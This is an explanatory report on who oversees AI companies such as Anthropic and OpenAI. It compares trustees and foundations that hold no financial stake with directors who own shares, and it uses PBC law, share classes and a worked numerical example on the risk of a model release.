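# Overseers of AI companies with and without a financial stake

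## Who oversees AI companies, and what counts as a financial stake

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are businesses with outside investors. Unlike an ordinary company, each has also placed another body above its business. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a small group of trustees who elect a majority of the company's board and have no claim on its profits. OpenAI has the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), a nonprofit that appoints every director of the business and owns about a quarter of it. Trustees, directors and controlling foundations are all overseers because they have formal power to supervise the company's managers, but they differ in what they stand to gain when the company does well.

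Whether an overseer has a financial stake matters most when safety and income conflict. Suppose a company has just finished a new AI model. Releasing it this month would bring in a great deal of money, but based on the company's own tests, there is a real chance, say one in fifty, that criminals could use it to hurt people who have never bought anything from the company. If the person with authority to delay the release owns part of the company, they lose money with every month of delay, which gives them a reason to hope the tests were too pessimistic. But they also lose money if a disaster ruins the company, so they have a reason to look closely at the risk. An overseer with no stake loses no money either by blocking the release or by keeping quiet.

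### What a board does, and for whom

Shareholders own a corporation but do not manage it. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives that job to the board of directors. In practice the board makes the largest decisions itself and chooses the chief executive, who hires everyone else.

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of why it wanted an unusual structure, lists the ways directors ordinarily answer to shareholders. Shareholders elect directors, can remove them, and are the only ones who can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares, so a director who makes the shareholders richer gets richer too.

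Directors of an ordinary corporation also have a legal duty to try to maximise its long-term value for the shareholders, and may take account of other people only as a means to that end. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies, restated this rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (Cook, 2026).

A conventional board can still refuse a dangerous release, and often should, because lawsuits and lost customers cost shareholders money. But it has less reason to prevent external harm, which falls on people outside the company and is not fully charged to it. Anthropic argues that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect how a deal affects them, while the general public has no contract with the company and so no way to charge it for harm. Factory pollution is the textbook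 example. Anthropic expects AI to cause far larger external harms, and law and custom have not caught up with the technology. Anthropic is explaining its own design here, but the economics is standard. If this reasoning is right, a board that serves its shareholders faithfully will expose everyone else to too much risk.

### Votes without profits, and profits without votes

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and economic rights, meaning a claim on the company's profits and on the price if someone buys the company. A company can separate the two by creating several classes of shares, each with a different mix of votes and economic rights.

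Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public the following month, gives a clear example of how voting power can be separated from economic rights. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have economic rights and one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, have the same economic rights and almost no votes. The company's seven founders control a single Class F share, which has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Trust's Class T stock also has no economic rights, but it lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

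Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Trust fills four, and the general vote, which the founders control, fills the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A member of the public who buys Class A shares therefore gets a claim on the profits but very little say. The Trust's seats may not all be filled, though. In early October 2026, the forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors elected by the Trust and one seat vacant since a resignation in May.

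The phrase "no economic rights" describes a share, not the person who votes it. A founder who votes through Class F shares, which have no economic rights, may still have a large financial stake through other classes.

OpenAI has a different arrangement, in which the Foundation holds equity but its votes do not depend on the size of its holding. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the business and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Only the Foundation has the special rights to appoint the directors and to replace them at any time.

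### What a public benefit corporation must balance

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which is OpenAI's business, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty than the one Cook described for ordinary boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's founding document. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI Group shares the Foundation's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

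Delaware has little case law on how much the duty to balance constrains anyone. The state created the PBC in 2013, and no court there ruled on PBC directors' duties until Cook did in July 2026. His case concerned MPower, a PBC that lends to international students and was short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered $20 million on terms that would eventually give them nearly 85%. A committee of three directors with no interest in the deal approved it without a shareholder vote, although holders of more than half the stock had asked for one. Some shareholders sued.

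Cook dismissed the case. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must get the best price they reasonably can. He held that PBC directors have no such duty to pursue price alone, because it would contradict their duty to balance three interests. He then applied a safe harbour, a rule that protects directors from liability if they meet its conditions. It covers a PBC director's balancing decision if the decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Cook read the last condition as barring only waste, meaning a decision in which the company got nothing at all for what it gave up. The shareholders' complaint did not defeat the safe harbour because it was only about the search for a better price, which concerns one of the three interests.

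Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a disinterested and informed PBC board should have "significant protection and flexibility". (Simmerman was one of the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust.) On that reading, a board that held back a profitable model for safety reasons would have little to fear from angry shareholders. But a board that released the model could use the same safe harbour, and members of the public could not sue it for neglecting the public benefit, because the Delaware Code gives directors no duty to them on that account. The PBC form therefore permits caution but does very little to compel it. Anthropic concedes that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders or align their incentives with the public's. Much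 therefore depends on who the directors are, who can replace them, and what each of these people has to gain.

### What counts as a stake

A director with a large shareholding may count as "disinterested" under that safe harbour when the board votes on a risky release. Under the same section of the Delaware Code, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest over how to balance the three interests, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule for "independent" directors. Even a significant shareholding does not by itself disqualify them, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

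Independent directors are usually meant to stop executives from taking the company's money for themselves, and a director who owns shares has good reason to do that. Such a director may have less reason to prevent harm to people outside the company, since shareholders may profit from it. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Clarke (2006) complained that lawmakers and scholars treat independent, outside and disinterested directors as the same, although they serve different purposes. He also argued that the rules on directors' shareholdings are inconsistent because few people have worked out why they want such directors. He cited a study of Japanese boards that counted anyone with a past or concurrent career elsewhere as an outsider. That could include a partner in a law firm whose main client was the company, and findings about such people are weak evidence about directors with no business ties.

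An overseer with no stake is financially disinterested in a strict sense. They hold no shares or options, and their pay doesn't depend on how the company performs. Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested".

A personal stake is a financial interest whose gains go to the overseer as an individual. A director paid in company shares has one, and so does a founder on the board who owns part of the business.

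An institutional stake belongs to the overseeing body itself, and the gains pay for the body's work without enriching its members. The OpenAI Foundation's holding, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in October 2025, is an example.

An indirect tie is a prospect of money or advantage that reaches an overseer by some other route, such as a future job, a donation to the overseer's employer or an investment in one of the company's suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Although his move proves nothing about how he behaved as a trustee, it shows that a trustee who owns no shares can still have the prospect of a paid job at the company.

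These positions can overlap. A foundation's director might also own shares privately, in which case both the foundation and the director would have a stake in the same vote.

This report treats a foundation's stake differently from a director's own shares because the foundation's board members cannot spend its gains on themselves. If the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group was worth $130 billion, a decision that raised the company's value by 1% would add $1.3 billion to that stake. A director with $10 million in personal shares would gain $100,000 from the same decision, 13,000 times less than the Foundation, but could spend it personally.

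Greed is a smaller worry when an institution holds the stake, but a subtler worry replaces it. A director who would profit personally from a release has an obvious conflict of interest, and colleagues can discount that director's opinion. A foundation's director can argue, perhaps sincerely, that the money will pay for medical research. The argument may even be correct, because a charity that gives up a billion dollars also gives up the good that money would have done. The more useful the grants, the easier it becomes to accept a little more risk on behalf of strangers. Directors may also have a less noble motive, since running a very rich foundation brings more standing than running a modest one.

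OpenAI presents the connection as a strength because it links the Foundation's resources to the long-term value the business creates. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and in her view "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

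Three bodies come up often in arguments about financial stakes. One is OpenAI's nonprofit board as it was until November 2023. The board controlled the business, and its independent directors held no equity in it.

| Body | What it owns | Whom it appoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust | Class T stock, with no economic rights | Four of Anthropic's seven directors |
| OpenAI's board before November 2023 | No equity for its independent directors | OpenAI's chief executive |
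| The Foundation | 26% of OpenAI Group, as of October 2025 | All directors of OpenAI Group |

### What independent judgment about safety requires

Taking away an overseer's shares removes one motive for approving a dangerous release, but it doesn't give the overseer a motive to refuse or the knowledge of when to do so. To be effective, an overseer must be willing to refuse, well informed, competent, and able to keep its power after refusing.

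A financial stake most directly affects an overseer's willingness to act, but money is not the only influence on it. Hill and Nili (2024), in *Director Independence Reconceived*, point out that some of the most scandal-ridden companies had boards made up mostly of directors with no ties to management. Such directors may trust managers who know more than they do, or dislike making a scene. They may also fear losing their seats, or hope that a reputation for being agreeable will win them seats on other boards. Hill and Nili also argue that the usual idea of independence addresses the wrong danger. It developed to catch managers who are lazy or who enrich themselves, but many of the worst failures come from managers who pursue the company's goals too hard. Managers at an AI company racing to release its next model fit that description fairly well, and they may honestly believe that they are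 doing the right thing.

Overseers get most of their information from the people they supervise. Delaware law expects directors to learn "all material information reasonably available to them" before they decide, but what is available depends on what staff write down and pass upward. At General Motors, according to Hill and Nili, news of faulty ignition switches never reached the board in a form that showed how much it mattered. The company had said many of the right things about safety, but its culture put profit and cost-cutting first and did not reward people who brought bad news. Trustees are further removed from the engineers than directors are, so their rights to information matter even more. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote as the company's outside counsel, describes a broad right for the trustees to request information, with exceptions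 that allow the company to withhold some of it.

Overseers who have the test results must also be able to judge them, and few people can. Kahn lists the trustees as of October 2026: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Some decisions about AI do depend on security or economics, but whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon is a narrower technical question. So few people specialise in such questions that the same names recur. For example, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was one of the Trust's first trustees and joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Competent overseers are also somewhat less likely to be independent, since the people who understand frontier models best have often worked at the companies that build them or hope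 to.

Finally, overseers must still have the power to refuse after they have used it. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The episode therefore does not directly test a safety veto, but it does show that a board with undisputed legal authority was unable to uphold an unpopular decision.

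## How owning shares changes a decision about safety

The power to refuse a release makes little difference if the overseer would rather approve it. An example with invented numbers shows how owning shares affects that preference. A company worth $1,000 billion has a new model ready. Delaying the release would cost the company $30 billion. Releasing it now carries a probability p of an accident that would destroy the company and do $10,000 billion of harm to everyone else.

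### Two thresholds

Releasing now saves shareholders $30 billion but puts $1,000 billion at risk, so on average they gain only if p is below 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. Society also saves the $30 billion, but it risks $11,000 billion, because the external harm counts as well as the company. It gains on average only if p is below 30 ÷ 11,000, or about 0.27%.

The table gives the average gain from releasing now instead of waiting. Below 0.27%, shareholders gain more on average than everyone else loses. Between 0.27% and 3%, shareholders still gain, but less than everyone else loses. Above 3%, shareholders lose too.

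| Chance of accident | All shareholders | Holder of 26% | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | +$29bn | +$7.5bn | +$19bn |
| 1% | +$20bn | +$5.2bn | −$80bn |
| 5% | −$20bn | −$5.2bn | −$520bn |

The size of a holding does not change the threshold. A director with $10 million in shares and a foundation with 26% of the company both gain financially from release if the risk is no higher than 3%. A larger holding only makes the money matter more relative to the owner's other concerns.

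The gap exists because shareholders do not pay for the external harm. In their lecture *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities*, Armour and Gordon (2012) gave three conditions under which a higher share price is roughly good for society. The stock market must price companies well, investors must be able to spread their risks, and law and regulation must charge companies for the harm they do, which does not happen in the example.

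A court could try to correct this by ordering the company to pay for all the damage, but the company does not have $10,000 billion. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so will take no more care than if the damage were $30,000. He also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In the AI example, the threat of a lawsuit does not change the shareholders' threshold, because they would already lose everything they have in the company if the accident happened.

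Shareholders lose no more than that because of limited liability, the rule that a company's creditors and victims cannot pursue its shareholders' other property. If victims could take that property, and it were enough to cover the harm, the shareholders' threshold would fall to 0.27%. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, pointed out that limited liability only shifts risk onto somebody else. They had in mind lenders, who can charge a higher interest rate for bearing the risk, whereas a stranger injured in the accident had no chance to charge for it.

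How much this matters for real AI companies is open to dispute. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought that a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, might bankrupt many AI startups but not Google or Microsoft. He also doubted that unpayable damages were the industry's main problem, and asked whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. They probably wouldn't, but the harm in the example is 500 times larger than $20 billion. For accidents on that scale, the limit on what a company can pay is hard to dismiss.

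After a smaller accident, the company might survive and pay very little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether existing liability law can handle harm from AI, partly because victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice. Developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users may all share responsibility. If an accident still did $10,000 billion of external harm but cost the company only $100 billion, shareholders would gain from release even if the chance of the accident were as high as 30%.

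If $20 billion of the $30 billion cost of delay is business that would go to competitors, society loses only the other $10 billion, and its threshold drops to 0.09%. But users lose something by waiting for a better model, and a delay prevents no harm if a competitor releases an equally dangerous one the next week.

Competition also makes owners less willing to wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. They take 18 months when they compete, and 69 months under the common limit on the share of computing power devoted to research that is best for them jointly. These figures assume a scenario in which full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Because the calculation of the joint best pace leaves out losses to anyone else, cooperation among the owners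 would end the race without making them take harm to the public into account.

### What a foundation would have to believe

At a 1% risk, a foundation that owns 26% of the company gains $5.2 billion on average from release. If it cared only about its endowment, it would approve the release. But a charity ought to care about the harm too, and shareholders who do may not want the highest share price. Hart and Zingales (2017) argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that companies should follow their shareholders' wider preferences when harm is hard to separate from production.

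Suppose the foundation counts all the harm. Release makes the other shareholders $14.8 billion better off and people outside the company $100 billion worse off, a net loss of $85.2 billion to everyone except the foundation. To make up for that, each dollar of the foundation's extra $5.2 billion in grants would need to do as much good as about 16 ordinary dollars (85.2 ÷ 5.2).

Someone might believe this, because a dollar spent on vaccines for poor children may well do more than 16 times as much good as a dollar in a rich investor's account. But the accident would also harm poor people. The foundation could not plan to take the money now and help the victims later, because its shares would be worthless after the accident. Its directors would also have to defend to each other, and perhaps in public, the claim that their grants justify $100 billion of expected damage to strangers.

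It would be much easier to conclude that the risk is really 0.2%. At that figure, society gains $8 billion from release, the foundation gains too, and nobody has to defend a judgment about how many injuries a given amount of grant money justifies. A biased estimate of p is therefore a more likely danger than a foundation that openly puts its grants ahead of other people's safety.

### How a stake can bias the estimate

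Motivated reasoning is the tendency to find evidence more convincing when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. Even an honest director who wants to release a model may ask for a second opinion on an alarming test result but accept a reassuring result without one.

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested whether a financial stake alone can shift beliefs. Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past prices, which he described as wheat prices, and asked them to predict a later price. Half were "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and half were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy. Farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than bakers', on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not shrink the gap. The gap was £635 on the charts students found harder to predict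 and £269 on the easier ones.

These were small sums, and a 4% shift along a price scale is a much smaller error than misjudging a small probability by a factor of five. The finding about uncertainty is more worrying for AI, since there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate p. The wider evidence is also less settled than Mayraz's result suggests. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, called earlier evidence that people overestimate the chance of events they want "weak and controversial", though there was better evidence that they bet more heavily on such events. In two experiments, other traders took those bets as a sign of good information, and the market made wishful thinking worse. Something similar could happen on a board if members take a colleague's enthusiasm for a release as evidence that it is safe.

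Overseers with no financial stake can still be biased. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment in which people were assigned to advise either the buyer or the seller of a company. They were then asked for a private, impartial valuation and paid extra for accuracy. Independent experts had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were biased too. The kind of pay made no significant difference, but the experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

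The advisers also underestimated their own bias. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term "moral seduction" in an earlier paper on auditors, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing. If that is right, asking directors whether their shares affect their judgment will reveal very little. But a trustee who owns no shares and has come to feel part of the company's team may be no more impartial than a director who owns them.

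### Why options and warrants reward gambling

An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the shares rise above that price, the holder can buy them at the fixed price and keep the difference. If they fall below it, the holder doesn't buy, and loses no more from a collapse than from a small drop. A warrant, which is a right to receive or buy more shares if a stated condition is met, can work the same way.

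In the example, the company is worth $1,000 billion after a safe release, $970 billion after a delay and nothing after an accident. If an overseer's options pay out only on value above $950 billion, they pay out on $50 billion after a safe release and $20 billion after a delay. With an accident risk of p, the overseer expects to gain more from release than from delay when 50 × (1 − p) is more than 20, so when the risk is below 60%. For an overseer with plain shares, the threshold was 3%. If the options paid out only above $970 billion, they would be worthless after a delay, and the overseer would expect to gain more from release at any risk below 100%.

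Jensen and Meckling applied the same reasoning to ordinary shares in a company with heavy debts. They observed that nobody would lend $100 million to a business in which the owner had put only $10,000. The owner would have a strong reason to choose projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because the lenders would bear most of the loss from failure. A wider range of possible results makes such shares more valuable, even if the average result stays the same. When an AI company risks harm it could never pay for, members of the public are in the lenders' position, but without having agreed to it.

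The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant as well as shares. A warrant gives its holder more or less reason to gamble depending on the condition attached to it, how far the company is from meeting that condition, and how long the holder must wait.

### The case for giving overseers a stake

There is also a serious case for overseers owning shares, which starts from the fact that people take better care of their own property. Jensen and Meckling opened their paper with Adam Smith's complaint that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it with "the same anxious vigilance" as their own. They called the resulting losses agency costs, which include what owners spend on watching the agents who act for them, what the agents spend on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the losses that remain because the agents' decisions still differ from what the owners would have wanted.

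Jensen and Meckling's main example in "Theory of the Firm" (1976) is a manager who owns a whole company and then sells part of it. At first, a dollar wasted on a grander office costs him a dollar. Once he owns 95%, it costs him 95 cents, and he wastes more as his share falls. They thought a loss of effort was probably a more serious problem than the waste. A manager with a small share may avoid a promising project because learning a new technology is too much trouble or because the project would make him anxious.

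The theory is about managers and company value, but it extends naturally to overseers. A director who owns shares has a reason to read the test results, question the executives and prevent a ruinous mistake. How much this incentive benefits the public depends on what the director might find.

Suppose the best current estimate of p is 1%, and a further test would reveal the true risk. In one case, there is a 10% chance that the risk is 10%, and otherwise it is zero. Shareholders would cancel the release after a bad result, so the test is worth $7 billion to them. In the other case, the risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. Shareholders would release the model either way, so the test is worth nothing to them, but it is worth $15 billion to society, which would delay at 2% and release at zero. A director who thinks like a shareholder will therefore investigate dangers that might ruin the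 company, but has no financial reason to look for smaller dangers that could still be disastrous for everyone else.

Supporters of stakes also argue that shares make a director care about the company's long-run value. This is an advantage over an annual sales bonus, which an executive could collect before any accident happened. A director who must keep the shares for ten years has a lot to lose from a disaster in year five. But the example already accounts for long-run value, because the $1,000 billion is the value of all the company's expected future profits. Long-term shareholders still gain from release when the chance of a disaster is as high as 3%.

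Fear for the company's survival can work against safety. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from accidents may take more care than is efficient, while companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor profits take too little. AI startups that spend far more than they earn have good reason to fear poor profits. If a delay would cost the company $200 billion because investors might abandon it, shareholders would gain from a release with a risk of up to 20%.

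The hardest argument to answer against overseers with no financial stake is that they have little personal incentive to refuse a release. Refusing means long hours, angry colleagues and perhaps public ridicule, and the overseer earns nothing by being right. Overseers also bear little of the harm as individuals. At a 1% risk, the expected external harm is $100 billion, or $12.50 for each of the world's eight billion people, which is too little to motivate anyone to sit through a hostile board meeting. A fixed fee can pay overseers to attend, but it gives them no reason to oppose their colleagues. Disinterested oversight therefore relies on conscience, professional pride or fear of disgrace.

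Owning shares would give directors some motivation to act, but not always in favor of safety. At a 1% risk, a director with $10 million in shares gains $200,000 on average from release and has a reason to argue for it. At 5%, the same director loses $200,000 on average and may well oppose release more strongly than a trustee who owns no shares. A stake helps most when the board would otherwise be lazy and the danger is large enough to ruin the company. It does the most damage when the risk is tolerable for shareholders but intolerable for everyone else. In that case, a disinterested overseer with some other reason to act should do better. How strongly real directors respond to their shareholdings is an empirical question.

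### Owners who hold a little of everything

Some shareholders bear part of the harm a company does to others, because they own shares in other companies too. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2013) makes this point about banks. When a very important bank fails, investors with shares across the whole economy lose money on many of their holdings, so they should want the bank to take fewer risks than its managers want to take.

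Suppose a fund owns 1% of the AI company and 1% of every other company on the stock market, and $3,000 billion of the external harm would fall on those other companies. The fund now has 1% of $4,000 billion at risk, and its threshold falls from 3% to 0.75%. At a 1% risk, the fund would lose $100 million on average from release, so it should oppose release. If half the cost of delay were business lost to competitors that the fund also owned, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%.

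Funds that track the whole market have grown so large that scholars now discuss them as "universal owners". *Controlling Externalities* (2021) examines the claim that these funds might restrain companies where regulation has failed. Enriques and Romano want the law to use such shareholders in the companies most able to cause a catastrophe, while keeping other companies focused on their own value.

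The other $7,000 billion of harm in the example would still not count, because deaths, ruined homes and damage to democratic government affect a fund's accounts only indirectly. The fund might also own many businesses that would profit from using the new model, which would make it more eager for release. Spreading investments widely also leaves little reason to study any one company closely, so the owners with the broadest holdings may know the least about p.

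Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives universal owners much power over its board. Unlike a universal owner, a foundation with nearly all its wealth in one company has almost no financial reason to consider harm to the rest of the economy, so it must do so out of principle.

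## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: choosing the board without owning the profits

In the example of the $1,000 billion company, shareholders gain on average from a release whenever the risk is below 3%. Anthropic's trustees have no such threshold, because they own nothing that rises or falls in value with the company. They also cannot release a model or hold one back themselves. They choose four of the seven directors, and the board supervises the executives who run the company. How much the trustees' lack of a stake improves safety therefore depends on whom they choose and on who can undo the choice.

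### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for a beneficiary, who can sue them if they misuse it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, and its trustees must instead pursue a stated aim. That aim is the same as the company's. Anthropic explains that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the three interests of a public benefit corporation. They must therefore weigh safety against profit, as the directors do, rather than put safety first, but they have no share in the profit.

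A purpose trust has no beneficiary who can sue, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. Morley and colleagues write that the Trust's agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Neither is likely to sue over trustees being too lenient with the company. A large shareholder who cared strongly about safety might, but Morley and colleagues don't describe any right for members of the public to enforce the Trust.

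The Trust holds a single share of Class T stock. It held 1,000 until September 2026, when the company merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The change did not affect the Trust's power over the board. The share carries no vote on other matters that come before shareholders generally.

The Trust also gets advance notice of certain decisions. According to loops, who read the charter Anthropic adopted that September, these include the company transferring a sufficiently capable model and a majority of the shares changing hands.

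Press coverage sometimes credits the trustees with more power than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's own descriptions support that only indirectly. Trustees who learn of a plan in advance can argue against it, and they can replace the directors they chose if those directors won't listen.

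*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the company's prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A few months earlier, when it announced a new trustee, Anthropic called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Both descriptions can be accurate if the check consists of choosing directors, although that is a slow way to stop the company from doing something.

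### From one director to four

When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, the board had five seats and the Trust could fill one. It would gain the right to fill a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money, giving it a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an experimental design and because it thought young companies often work best with fewer people to satisfy.

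One of the fundraising milestones was fairly low, at $6 billion. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post about earlier versions of the charter, quotes a deadline that ran from when the board determined that the company had raised that amount. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. The Trust's directors became a majority about seventeen months later, which was late given how much the company had raised but within the four-year limit.

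The first director the Trust appointed to Anthropic's board was Jay Kreps, a software executive, who joined in 2024. The second was Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. In February 2026 Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, but did not say who had elected him. On 14 April the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

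Outsiders then had to guess which directors the company was counting. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who follows the Trust, first thought Liddell must be one of them, then decided Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was more likely. Later, loops listed Amodei as a director elected by ordinary shareholders and concluded by elimination that the Trust had elected Liddell. The public should not have to deduce whom a public-interest body has put on a board.

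The Trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May. His seat was still empty when loops counted in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the board had split along those lines, the Trust's directors would have lost.

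There is no sign that the board split, and directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them. A good search for a director can take months. But while the seat was empty, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and give its founders a controlling vote. The trustees had the power to restore their majority and did not use it in time for much of that work.

### How trustees get their seats

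Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, trustees have chosen their own successors. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they do this by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Morley and colleagues add that the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views.

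A right to comment is weaker than a veto, but it lets the people under supervision influence the choice of each new supervisor. One of them, Daniela Amodei, an executive and founder, sits on the nominating committee, which receives notice of new trustees. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic, excuses a "controlled company" from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has power over the board. Anthropic used this exemption to put Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

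Anthropic says it designed the Trust's arrangements to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. A flat fee would fit that aim, but shares or a bonus tied to results would not. Trustees' income from other sources is a separate issue.

The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who served for about seven months before taking his job at the company. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, who joined in the summer of 2026; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October.

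Between Cuéllar's departure in August and Stubbs's arrival, the Trust had three trustees, though it was designed for five. Kingston wondered whether investors had voted to shrink it, but the final prospectus still lists five positions, one of them vacant. Because a majority of the serving trustees picks the next one, two people may be enough to make the choice when only three are serving. A Trust that small depends heavily on each member's judgment.

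### What the flotation added

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, at an offer price of $83 a share. Alongside the public offering, it sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Zinner reports that the two sales came to nearly $120 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders.

The private buyers all received nonvoting Class N shares. Amazon and Google also hold this class, and after the sale they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. Several of these investors also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, under contracts that govern, among other things, when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner notes that suppliers therefore have contractual rights that their shares don't give them, though this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

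The founders gained the most power from the flotation. Their Class F share will keep its majority of the general vote however many new shares the company issues, and that vote fills the three board seats outside the Trust's control. Before the flotation, holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one of those three. Anthropic had created an investors' seat when it set up the Trust, so that investors' views would be directly represented on the board. Outside investors no longer control any seat by themselves.

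If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, who include the public. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then control the general vote. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder because a buyer cannot replace every director at once.

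Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. In the earlier example, a release with a 1% risk of disaster raises the company's value by 2% on average, which would add about $400 million to each founder's stake.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would cut the personal gain to $80 million. Founders who keep that pledge are somewhat like a foundation, because most of the gains go to good works. The charitable argument for accepting more risk then applies to them too.

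### The seat that decides the majority

For one of the Trust's four seats, a committee of the board can refuse the Trust's choice and refer it to a vote of employees. Without that seat, the Trust elects only three directors, the same number as the founders.

| Seats | Who elects the directors | What the deciders own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | The Trust | No shares |
| One | The Trust, unless the committee refuses its choice and refers it to employees | No shares for trustees; employees may own some |
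| Three | The general vote, which the founders control | About 240 million shares per founder |

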